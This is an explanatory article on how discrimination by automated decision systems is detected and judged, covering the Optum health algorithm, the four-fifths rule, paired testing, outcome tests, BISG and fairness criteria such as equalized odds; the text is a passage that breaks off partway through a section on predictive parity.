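# How discrimination by automated decision systems is measured and ethically judged

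## What does it mean to say that an automated decision system discriminates?

An automated decision system is software that makes or substantially shapes decisions about people, usually by turning data about a person into a score and comparing it with a cut-off. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers to sift applications, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and public authorities to choose which benefit claims to investigate. Their results often differ between groups. For example, a model may approve fewer women than men, or flag more Black people than white people. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have argued for about a decade over when such a difference amounts to discrimination, partly because they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

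### From past records to a decision

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan of $10,000. The bank wants to know whether she is a good risk, but software can't compute that directly, so its developers pick something measurable to predict, such as whether a borrower falls 90 days behind on payments within two years. This is the target variable. They gather records of past borrowers (income, debts, missed payments) and label each one according to whether that borrower defaulted by the chosen definition. A learning algorithm then fits a mathematical function to the records so that its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The function uses the new applicant's data to calculate a score, perhaps a 12 percent chance of default. The bank has set its cut-off at 10 percent, so the system refuses her. Thomsen's *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* describes the general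 pattern similarly: the software uses data to estimate the probability that a person has some target property, and the decision depends on which side of a threshold that probability falls.

The woman's score of 12 percent is accurate if about 12 in every 100 applicants with that score default, whether or not she would have been one of them. When software recognizes a face to unlock a phone, the match is already right or wrong. A prediction is harder to check, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains, because its accuracy depends on the outcomes of everyone who shares the score. And since the bank turned the woman down, nobody will find out whether she would have defaulted. Her case alone will seldom show whether the system discriminates, so most of the evidence compares groups.

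### Three senses of the word

To discriminate can simply mean to tell cases apart, which a credit model must do to be useful. For *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) searched US legal databases for disputes over algorithms and had to discard cases in which "discriminate" meant only "discern".

More narrowly, a system discriminates when it treats members of a protected group worse than others, or leaves them worse off. Members of the group share a protected characteristic, which is a trait such as race, sex, age or disability that law or ethics restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. This definition is still descriptive, so an act can be discrimination without being morally bad at all. Thomsen uses the word this way in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*.

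In ordinary speech, people usually use "discrimination" to condemn something. In an article on harm, Thomsen follows that usage and counts an act as discrimination only if it is morally bad in some respect, although other considerations may outweigh the badness. Thomsen doubts that this is the best definition in general and adopts it there because it makes the discussion easier. Either a moral or a neutral definition works if it is used consistently. If a critic shows that a lender approves Black applicants less often, the critic has not yet shown that the lender did something wrong, and the lender does not answer the critic by replying that its model is good at telling safe borrowers from risky ones. "Disparity" is a more useful word for the measured difference because it doesn't imply that the difference is wrong.

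### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Thomsen contrasts an employer who refuses to hire women with one who refuses to hire anyone below average height. The height rule applies to both sexes but excludes far more women than men.

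Thomsen distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination in software by the variables a model uses. A model that predicts a higher house price when the seller is male directly treats men and women differently, because sex is one of its variables. A model that uses only variables correlated with sex does so indirectly. Two of the US cases that Chien and colleagues collected illustrate the difference. The federal employment regulator alleged that iTutor's recruiting software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Rental applicants in Massachusetts alleged that SafeRent's tenant-screening program had a worse effect on Black and Hispanic people who held housing vouchers. Both cases ended in settlements.

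The closest US terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact, though they correspond only roughly. Chien and colleagues explain that disparate treatment involves intentional discrimination, while disparate impact covers practices that disproportionately harm a protected group and requires no proof of intent. Whether the law should cover unintended effects at all is disputed. Machine-learning papers often oversimplify both ideas, equating disparate treatment with any use of a protected variable and disparate impact with any unequal outcome, regardless of whether that outcome is justified.

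Intention is an awkward basis for distinguishing direct from indirect discrimination. The philosopher Andrew Altman, whom Thomsen quotes, classes the literacy tests that kept Black Americans from voting as direct discrimination. The tests did not mention race, but the people who wrote and applied them intended to exclude Black voters. Thomsen responds with the example of an employer who wants no women on the staff and so favors applicants from schools and with hobbies that he believes are male. His information is badly out of date, so the policy does not disadvantage women. Thomsen argues that the employer discriminated in choosing the policy, but that the policy itself did not discriminate. In the opposite case, which is probably more common in practice, a developer includes sex as an input to a hiring model without meaning to harm anyone, and the model gives women lower scores because they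 are women.

### How a disparity arises without intent

*Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a law-review article by Barocas and Selbst (2016), brought unintentional discrimination by automated systems to wide attention. Barocas and Selbst testified to the US employment regulator that the article aimed to explain why data-driven decisions can discriminate unintentionally and how US employment law would treat them. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, credit the article with helping to prompt the research field now called algorithmic fairness. Unintentional discrimination arises from ordinary steps in building a model.

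An automated decision system can discriminate because of the target variable it is trained to predict. An employer who wants good employees has to use a recorded measure, such as sales, length of service or a supervisor's rating. If women in that firm tend to leave sooner than men but sell just as much, a model trained on length of service will rank them lower than a model trained on sales. The lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning (or Fairness by Design)* (2016) present this choice as the "art" of data mining, since the right target is often not obvious and the developer has to define it.

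Even when a system has a sensible target, the labels used to train it can be skewed. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their records show arrests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) considers two people with the same number of past arrests, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. If where people live has little effect on how they behave, the person in that neighborhood has probably committed fewer offenses, since it takes fewer there to build up the same record. Police are still more likely to arrest that person again. A model that includes the neighborhood therefore gets better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime. The paper proves more generally that developers should leave out an input if, holding the other inputs fixed, it correlates with the recorded outcome in one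 direction and with the true outcome in the other. Nobody observes the true outcome in criminal justice, so applying the rule there requires an assumption about how people behave.

Medical researchers can sometimes check a label against the condition it is meant to record. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, studied 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood at enrollment, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range, 19 percent had no record of diabetes. For anemia, the figure was 62 percent. The researchers then used models to select which tenth of the participants without a recorded diagnosis to test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23 to 29 percent fewer people with disease-range values than models trained on the blood results.

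For anemia, the gaps in the record were larger among white and less deprived participants. Over five years, recognition was 14 percentage points higher in non-white than in white participants, and 11 points higher in the most deprived fifth than in the least deprived. An evaluator therefore has to check which groups a skewed label hurts, and can't assume that they are poorer and non-white patients.

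Having too little data on a group causes a different problem. Developers usually fit a model to minimize its total error, and a small group contributes little to that total, so the model can fit the majority's pattern even where the minority's differs. According to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, the Framingham score, an estimate of heart-disease risk, worked well for white people of European descent but misjudged risk in others. Larger groups can also have incomplete records. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* describes asthma models whose error rate was about 35 percent higher for the poorest quarter of children than for better-off children. Relevant records were missing for 41 percent of the poorest children and 24 percent of the others.

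An obvious precaution, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", is to delete race or sex from the data. Few of them think it is enough, because the permitted data can include proxies, which carry information about a protected characteristic. A zip code helps predict race in a segregated city, and a first name helps predict sex almost anywhere. If race predicts the target in the historical records, any combination of inputs that reconstructs race will reduce the model's error, and the learning algorithm can find that combination without anyone intending it. Removing the zip code as well may not help much. Prince and Schwarcz argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that a system denied the most intuitive proxies will find less intuitive ones.

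Some inputs are both proxies and relevant. In Thomsen's example, a model that predicts basketball skill from height will score men higher on average, but height does matter in basketball. The case would be different if height predicted performance in an office job only because sex did. Many real inputs are partly relevant and partly proxies. A person's count of past offenses may help to predict future ones, but Kusner and Loftus point out that it can also reflect racial bias in policing, which leaves developers to choose between discarding nearly all their data and keeping biased data. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls the problem "redundant encodings" and offers no formula for it. It is not obvious how strongly an input must correlate with race before the correlation becomes worrying, or how relevant the input must be to excuse it.

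### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

One American case documents the effect of a target variable especially well. Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to pick candidates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by the health-services company Optum.

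Outside researchers can rarely see a commercial model's inputs and target. Here they had both, along with the later health and spending of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the year ahead. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

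Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with equal scores. The two groups had similar later costs, at $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients at the median score, but Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The two findings are consistent because less money is spent on the care of Black patients. Annual spending was $1,801 lower for them than for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers pointed to other possible obstacles, including transport, competing demands from work and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of spending will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick white patient.

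To test how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
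| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected, from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the spending, which matters because the program was partly meant to save money. The study's abstract gives a larger rise, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. For that figure, the researchers kept the original scores instead of retraining the model, and replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick.

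Doctors made the final enrollment decisions, but they corrected only a little of the gap. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Among patients with similar scores, random selection would have made that share 18.3 percent, and selecting those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Working with the researchers, it tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about the Optum algorithm in 2019, according to a news report listed by the AI Incident Database. In 2020, Congress asked a federal health agency to review health-care algorithms based on race and ethnicity, according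 to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. That description does not fit the Optum model very well, because race was not one of its inputs.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reanalyzed the data, using a synthetic version released to protect patients' privacy. They kept cost as the target but removed past spending and demographic details from the inputs. The model with fewer inputs found more high-need patients than the full model at every program size, and also more Black patients. A hospital that has to use a poor target can apparently still get better results by removing some inputs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for detecting a distorted target and choosing a fairer one, which its developers tested on 1,024 patients from the same kind of data. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial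 Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, treat a biased target as a separate concern from the use of race and from unequal decision or error rates.

Evaluating a system like this involves two separate tasks. The first is to establish a disparity by showing that groups fare differently, by how much, and on what measure. The choice of measure matters because checking the Optum scores only against later spending would have revealed little wrong. The second task is to judge the disparity, which more data of the same kind cannot settle. The hospital's records show that equally sick patients received unequal scores. Whether places should go to the sickest patients or to those whose care would otherwise cost the most depends on what the program is for and on what makes unequal treatment wrong.

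## How is a discriminatory effect detected?

The researchers who studied the Optum algorithm had its scores, its inputs and the patients' later health records. Most evaluators have much less data. Often they know only who applied, who was selected and perhaps which group each person belonged to, so investigations usually start by comparing selection rates.

### Comparing selection rates

A selection rate is the share of a group that a system approves, shortlists or flags. The adverse impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's selection rate divided by that of the most favored group. If a hiring model shortlists 45 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, the ratio is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75.

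Under guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), the federal regulator of US employers, enforcement agencies generally regard a value below four-fifths, or 0.8, for this ratio as evidence of adverse impact. The hiring model fails this four-fifths rule.

Unlike the ratio, a significance test accounts for how many people applied. The evaluator assumes that women and men had the same chance of being shortlisted, then calculates how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. In the example, 105 of the 200 applicants made the shortlist, or 52.5 percent. If that were everyone's true chance, the gap between two groups of 100 would vary by luck with a standard deviation of about 7.1 percentage points. The actual gap of 15 points is 2.1 standard deviations from zero (z = 2.1). According to the First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014),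 a federal appeals court ruling on police drug tests, most federal courts set the threshold for significance at 1.96 standard deviations, which luck alone would exceed about 5 percent of the time.

So the model fails both tests. With much smaller or larger groups, the tests can disagree:

| Selected in each group | Adverse impact ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
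| 9 of 20 and 12 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Yes | No |
| 45 of 100 and 60 of 100 | 0.75 | 2.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 9,500 of 10,000 and 9,800 of 10,000 | 0.97 | 11.5 | No | Yes |

With 20 applicants in each group, chance alone produces a gap this large about a third of the time. With 10,000 in each group, chance can be ruled out even though the ratio of selection rates is close to 1. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies on the ratio because even minor gaps become statistically significant in samples of thousands.

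A ratio near 1 can still be misleading. In the last row, the system refuses 5 percent of one group and 2 percent of the other, so refusal is two and a half times as common in the first. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that counting refusals instead of approvals generally gives a different ratio.

The choice between a test of statistical significance and the four-fifths rule mattered in the Boston case, where the police department tested its officers' and cadets' hair for cocaine. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black employees came back positive, compared with 30 of 10,885 on white employees. The gap is only about one percentage point, but it is 7.14 standard deviations from zero. The department replied that the gap was too small to matter under the four-fifths rule. Nearly everyone passed, so the ratio of the pass rates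 was 0.99.

The trial court largely agreed, but the First Circuit did not. It imagined a force that fires 90 of its 500 Black officers and none of its 1,200 white ones. Because 82 percent of the Black officers and all of the white ones keep their jobs, the firings would pass the four-fifths rule. If the rule compared firing rates instead, it would be too strict, since firing a single Black officer and no white ones would violate it. The court decided that plaintiffs at the first stage of a case must show that chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but not that the gap is large. A New York appeals court took a different view in 1991, finding no disparate impact where the gap was statistically significant but "of limited magnitude".

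The figure of 7.14 also depends on pooling eight years of tests. The department objected that it had tested many of the same people every year, so the results were not independent. The objection is reasonable in principle, but the department raised it late and never showed how much the repeated testing affected the figure.

The EEOC meant its rule to be applied with judgment. A smaller gap can count as a discriminatory effect if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small or a recruiting drive has made the pool of candidates unusual. Computer scientists have tended to drop these exceptions. Watkins and colleagues trace how the 0.8 threshold alone entered fairness software under the name "disparate impact". The formula they criticize also uses the majority as its reference group, whereas the guidelines use the group with the highest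 selection rate.

Evaluators also have to decide who belongs in the comparison. To find out whether women are underrepresented among firefighters serving Brooklyn, they could compare the firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some lawsuits have failed because the plaintiffs chose too broad a population. Comparing only applicants can miss the effect of automated advertising. If an algorithm shows a job ad mostly to men, few women will apply, but the selection rates for male and female applicants may still look equal.

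A hiring process can also look fair overall when one of its steps is unfair. For example, a résumé filter might reject more women than men, and interviewers might later offset this by favoring women. Under the guidelines' "bottom line" policy, agencies usually leave the separate steps alone if the whole process shows no adverse impact, so the filter's effect could go unnoticed.

The guidelines may be withdrawn. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that they are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not amend Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, or end private and state-law claims. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed withdrawal had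 gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and other agencies could keep using the guidelines after that.

### Comparing similar people

Selection rates can differ because the groups differ in ways that affect the decision. If one group of loan applicants has lower incomes and more missed payments, it will get fewer loans under almost any sensible model. Evaluators therefore try to compare similar people, usually by regression, a statistical technique that estimates how well group membership predicts the decision with other factors held constant. New York's financial regulator used it to investigate complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women. As Chien and colleagues recount, the bank could explain each decision by factors such as credit score,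 debts and income, and in 2021 the regulator reported no evidence of unlawful discrimination.

Whether a lender appears biased can depend on which factors the evaluator adjusts for. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, describe two opposite mistakes. Omitted-variable bias can make a fair lender appear biased, for example when lending officers look at payment history but the evaluator's data lack it. Included-variable bias, a term they take from the legal scholar Ian Ayres, can make a biased lender appear fair because the evaluator adjusts for a factor that should be left out.

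Ayres's example is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 Supreme Court case that established disparate impact in US law. Duke Power required a high school diploma for promotion, which drastically limited how many Black employees were eligible and had little to do with the work. Suppose 60 percent of white workers and 20 percent of Black workers have diplomas, and the company promotes half of the diploma holders in each group. Then 30 percent of white workers and 10 percent of Black workers are promoted. But among workers with diplomas, the promotion rate is 50 percent in both groups, so an analyst who holds education constant will find no disparity. Holding neighborhood constant similarly hides the effect of redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in minority neighborhoods.

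Credit scores are a harder case. They may well help predict missed payments, but an evaluator who holds them constant will not see any disadvantage that went into them. Whether that disadvantage should count is partly an ethical question. Tenants who sued SafeRent argued that its screening score relied on credit scores, which tend to be lower for Black and Hispanic applicants for historical reasons. Chien and colleagues call this "cascading algorithmic bias", in which one system passes a disparity on to the next.

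Jung and colleagues propose holding constant only the risk that the decision-maker has a legitimate reason to care about. A diploma, for example, counts only as far as it predicts performance. The analyst first estimates each person's risk from all the available data, including race, and then compares how often people from different groups receive a given decision at the same level of risk. Finally, the analyst calculates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn the result.

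They tried this on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011, defining risk as the chance that a search would turn up a weapon. Police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated risk. The gap was substantially larger than in an ordinary regression that controlled for everything in the data.

The method still needs a reliable outcome measure. Whether a weapon is found is fairly concrete, but if the outcome were medical spending, even the Optum algorithm would have looked fair.

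### Changing only the name

In a paired test, testers invent similar applicants instead of looking for real ones. They submit two applications that are identical except for a name, or another signal of group membership, and compare the responses. Suppose they send a pair to each of 200 employers. Forty employers call both applicants, 130 call neither, 20 call only the one with a typically white name and 10 call only the one with a typically Black name. If the name made no difference, the 30 employers who called only one applicant would split about evenly. A split of 20 to 10 is 1.8 standard deviations from even, which is suggestive but not statistically significant, so testers need many pairs.

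Software is easier to test than employers because an evaluator with access to a model can run thousands of pairs. If the model always gives the same score to the same data, a single changed score proves that the name mattered in that case. Language models can give different answers on different runs, so testing them requires statistics again. *AgentFairBench* (2026) reports tests of AI agents on invented profiles whose names suggest a race and sex. The adverse impact ratio fell below 0.8 in only one of 34 comparisons. In that hiring test, Anthropic's Sonnet model selected 50.0 percent of profiles with white male names and 64.6 percent of those with Black female names, a ratio of 0.774. A formula with white men as the fixed reference group would have given 1.29, well above 0.8. The test used only 24 profiles, which do not represent any real applicant pool, and with so few, a ratio can easily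 fall below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

Paired tests are good at finding direct discrimination but can miss indirect discrimination entirely. An employer who hires nobody below average height would treat a man and a woman of equal height identically, even though the rule excludes more women than men. Finding proxies takes other methods, such as reviewing individual inputs. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) documents this practice among US lenders. Names can also be ambiguous signals, since they can suggest age or social class as well as race, and Jung and colleagues doubt that anyone can rigorously define the effect of race on its own.

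### Following up the people who were selected

The economist Gary Becker proposed detecting discrimination by looking at how decisions turn out. If a bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard than white ones, the Black applicants it accepts should repay more often than the white applicants it accepts. Becker's outcome test therefore treats a higher repayment rate among minority borrowers as a sign of discrimination. The test needs no list of factors to hold constant, which helps explain why it has become "one of the most popular empirical approaches to detecting discrimination", as *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes it.

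The outcome test compares average repayment rates, while discrimination occurs in decisions about applicants near the cutoff for approval. Jung and colleagues imagine white applicants who have either a 95 percent or a 50 percent chance of repaying, and Black applicants who have either a 99 percent or a 50 percent chance. A bank that lends to everyone with at least a 90 percent chance applies the same standard to both groups. But its white borrowers repay 95 percent of the time and its Black borrowers 99 percent, so the test wrongly indicates discrimination against Black applicants.

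The test can also miss discrimination against Black applicants. Suppose every creditworthy white applicant has a 99 percent chance of repaying, while creditworthy Black applicants have either a 95 percent or a 92 percent chance. The bank requires 90 percent from white applicants and 94 percent from Black applicants. Its white borrowers repay more often, so the test suggests that the bank holds them to a stricter standard, even though it rejects Black applicants with a 92 percent chance whom it would have accepted had they been white.

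Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) found signs of it in 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, where it can make the outcome test misleading. Their alternative, the threshold test, jointly estimates each group's spread of risk and the standard that police applied to that group. Jung and colleagues caution that the threshold test's results depend partly on the statistical model's assumptions and that running it takes considerable expertise.

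Automated systems make this easier, since they usually record a score and a cut-off. An evaluator who can see both doesn't have to infer the standard, and can compare the later outcomes of people whose scores were just good enough. To get access to these records, the evaluator needs the company's cooperation or a court order.

### Counting errors when outcomes are missing

Another approach is to compare a system's error rates across groups. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system wrongly predicts to have it. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses. Who is harmed by each kind of error depends on what the system predicts. In a complaint about the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that its facial recognition system falsely matched shoppers to suspected shoplifters, and was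 especially likely to do so if they were Black, Latino, Asian or female. Such false positives harm innocent customers. Chien and colleagues quote the complaint's figure of more than 900 alerts in five days for a single stored image.

To calculate an error rate from a count of alerts, however, an evaluator would also need to know how many innocent people in each group walked past the cameras. The Boston officers had a similar problem. They argued that the hair test produced false positives in hair types common among Black people, while the department cited studies in which urine and blood tests showed similar racial differences. The share of positive results could not settle this dispute because nobody had an independent record of who had used cocaine.

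In lending, error rates are hard to measure because a bank sees repayment only for the applicants it approves. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications from one group and approves 700, of whom 665 repay and 35 default. The bank doesn't know how many of the 300 people it refused would have repaid. If 60 percent of them would have defaulted, it wrongly refused 120 good borrowers, and its false positive rate (the share of good borrowers it refused) is 120 out of 785, or 15 percent. If only 20 percent would have defaulted, the rate is 240 out of 905, or 27 percent. The bank's records are compatible with any rate from 0 to 31 percent.

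Many evaluations leave out the people who were refused, which can hide the applicants whom a biased model misjudged. Estimating their outcomes with a second model helps little if that model was trained on approved borrowers, who may differ from the rest in ways the data do not show. The most direct solution is to approve a random sample of applicants below the cut-off and observe the outcomes, but a bank would lose money on some of them, and a court could hardly release dangerous defendants as an experiment. Researchers can sometimes use existing random variation instead, such as cases that an office assigns at random to strict and lenient officials. According to Chien and colleagues, such methods are often impossible with the available data.

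### When nobody has recorded race

Every group comparison requires knowing who belongs to which group. Mortgage lenders in the US must report this information, and a lawsuit over racial disparities at Navy Federal Credit Union drew on research that used those reports. For most other loans, the law bars lenders from considering protected characteristics, and so generally from collecting them. Allstate, an insurer sued over its pricing, had no record of its policyholders' race, so when it settled in 2007, the parties could not identify the people they were supposed to notify.

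Investigators often fall back on Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which estimates race from a person's surname and address. Suppose census data show that half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white. Suppose also that the applicant's neighborhood is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans but only 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. A Black person is therefore four times as likely as a white person to live there, and the estimated probability that the applicant is Black rises from 50 to 80 percent. The calculation assumes that, within each racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

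BISG's errors are systematic and can distort the measured gap. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so BISG relies heavily on address and tends to mistake Black residents of white neighborhoods for white people. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 Black applicants, a lender approves half of the 600 who live in mostly Black areas and 70 percent of the 400 who live in mostly white ones. It also approves 70 percent of white applicants. The true approval rate for Black applicants is 58 percent, and the adverse impact ratio is 0.83. If BISG counts the 400 as white, the measured rate drops to 50 percent and the ratio to 0.71, so a lender that passes the four-fifths rule appears to fail it. Errors unrelated to approval instead make a real gap look smaller, because they mix the two groups together.

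Using the probabilities directly, instead of assigning each person to a single group, preserves more information but doesn't remove this bias. Chien and colleagues point to newer methods for checking how much a result depends on the imputation, but say investigators still struggle to reflect the uncertainty in their final figures.

Asking people their race would be more accurate than inferring it, but it creates a sensitive record that a company could leak or misuse. Without such records, discrimination is harder to prove. The 1978 guidelines were meant to address both problems by having employers keep data on race and sex, with safeguards against improper use. BISG also raises privacy concerns, because it attaches a guess about race to people who never disclosed it and may not know the guess exists. Meta's 2022 settlement of a federal case over its housing ads called for a "privacy-enhanced"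 version of BISG.

US regulators are giving up a source of data. Since 1966, large employers have had to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year by type of job. These reports cover employees, not applicants, so they could never be used to calculate selection rates, but they helped the EEOC identify companies to investigate. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing them along with several related reports. On December 8, its members voted 2–1 to end the requirement for large companies, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

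### What researchers measure and what investigators must prove

Academic papers on algorithmic fairness typically assume that the researcher has a full data set, including each person's group and outcome. The researcher calculates an error rate or other measure for each group, then adjusts the model to reduce the gap. Chien and colleagues compared this kind of work with 15 US enforcement actions and found that investigators needed a different approach, because companies gave them incomplete or inconsistent records, sometimes deliberately. An investigator who can see only certain years of data may reach a different conclusion from one who can see them all.

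Courts also want to know what caused a disparity. When one system uses another's output, a plaintiff may have to show whether the disparity comes from a tenant-screening formula, from the credit score it uses or from something outside both. Chien and colleagues write that courts generally require a disparity to be large as well as statistically significant, although the Boston ruling was an exception. Their list of 15 cases is incomplete, and many were settled, so the cases are better evidence of what plaintiffs allege than of what persuades a judge.

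Even a proven disparity may be lawful if the practice serves a business need. The plaintiff can then try to show that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose about as well. Homeowners suing State Farm over its claims-processing software raised this possibility in their complaint. Researchers have found that equally accurate models can produce quite different disparities, which suggests that such alternatives often exist. But they have no efficient way to search for one, and a plaintiff without the company's data can hardly search at all. Under the Justice Department's 2026 opinion, plaintiffs would have to identify an equally effective alternative and prove that the specific hiring practice directly caused the unequal results.

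## What do the main fairness criteria require?

A fairness criterion is a condition that a system's decisions or scores must meet, such as equal approval rates. Some researchers treat the criteria as necessary conditions for fairness, while others, as Eva (2024) notes in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, treat failing one only as evidence of unfairness. Most criteria compare groups using three facts about each person: their group, the decision they received and what they went on to do. A lender never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid, but an invented example can include this information.

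Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 loan applicants. In A, 800 would repay a loan, and in B, 500 would. The lender approves 800 people in A, of whom 720 repay, and 400 people in B, of whom 360 repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Approved applicants who repay | 720 of 800 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Good borrowers refused | 80 of 800 (10%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |
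| Defaulters approved | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 500 (8%) |

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means that an applicant would repay, and Y = 0 means that the applicant would default. Ŷ = 1 means that the lender approves the application. The vertical bar means "among", so P(Ŷ = 1 | A) is the approval rate among applicants in group A.

### Equal approvals and equal errors

Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in every group:

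P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B)

The lender fails demographic parity because it approves 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. The adverse impact ratio compares the same two rates by dividing the lower by the higher, which gives 0.5 here. Demographic parity doesn't depend on repayment, so an evaluator can check it without knowing who repaid.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that this is also demographic parity's weakness. A lender could approve 400 people from each group, choosing the safest applicants in A and drawing names at random in B. It would achieve demographic parity even though about half of its borrowers in B would default. This can happen without ill will if the lender has little data on B. Demographic parity can also rule out decisions based on a perfect forecast. A lender that approved exactly the people who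 would repay would violate it by approving 80 percent of A and 50 percent of B.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead, which compares people who have the same outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0

With y = 1, the formula requires good borrowers to have the same chance of approval in both groups. With y = 0, it requires the same for defaulters. The lender in the example fails both requirements, because it approves 90 percent of good borrowers in A but 72 percent in B, and 40 percent of defaulters in A but 8 percent in B. A lender with perfect forecasts would meet both, since it would approve every good borrower and no defaulters in either group.

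Equal opportunity is a weaker form of equalized odds that requires equal approval rates only among good borrowers, not among people who would default. To match group A's rate of 90 percent, the lender would have to approve 450 of the 500 good borrowers in group B, instead of 360.

Researchers usually state equalized odds in terms of false positive and false negative rates. The model here predicts repayment, so a false positive is an applicant who gets a loan and defaults. In the earlier lending example, it was a good borrower whom the lender refused.

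As of June 2026, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness wrongly defined the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait divided by the number predicted to have it. The correct denominator is the number of people who do not have the trait. The entry's formula gives the share of positive predictions that are wrong, which belongs to a different criterion. With repayment as the predicted trait, that formula gives 80 out of 800 in A and 40 out of 400 in B. Both are 10 percent, so the lender would seem to treat the groups equally. The actual false positive rates are 80 out of 200 in A and 40 out of 500 in B, or 40 percent and 8 percent.

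### Predictions that mean the same in each group

That criterion is predictive parity. It requires a positive prediction to be correct equally often in each group:

P(Y = 1 | A, Ŷ = 1) = P(Y = 1 | B, Ŷ = 1)

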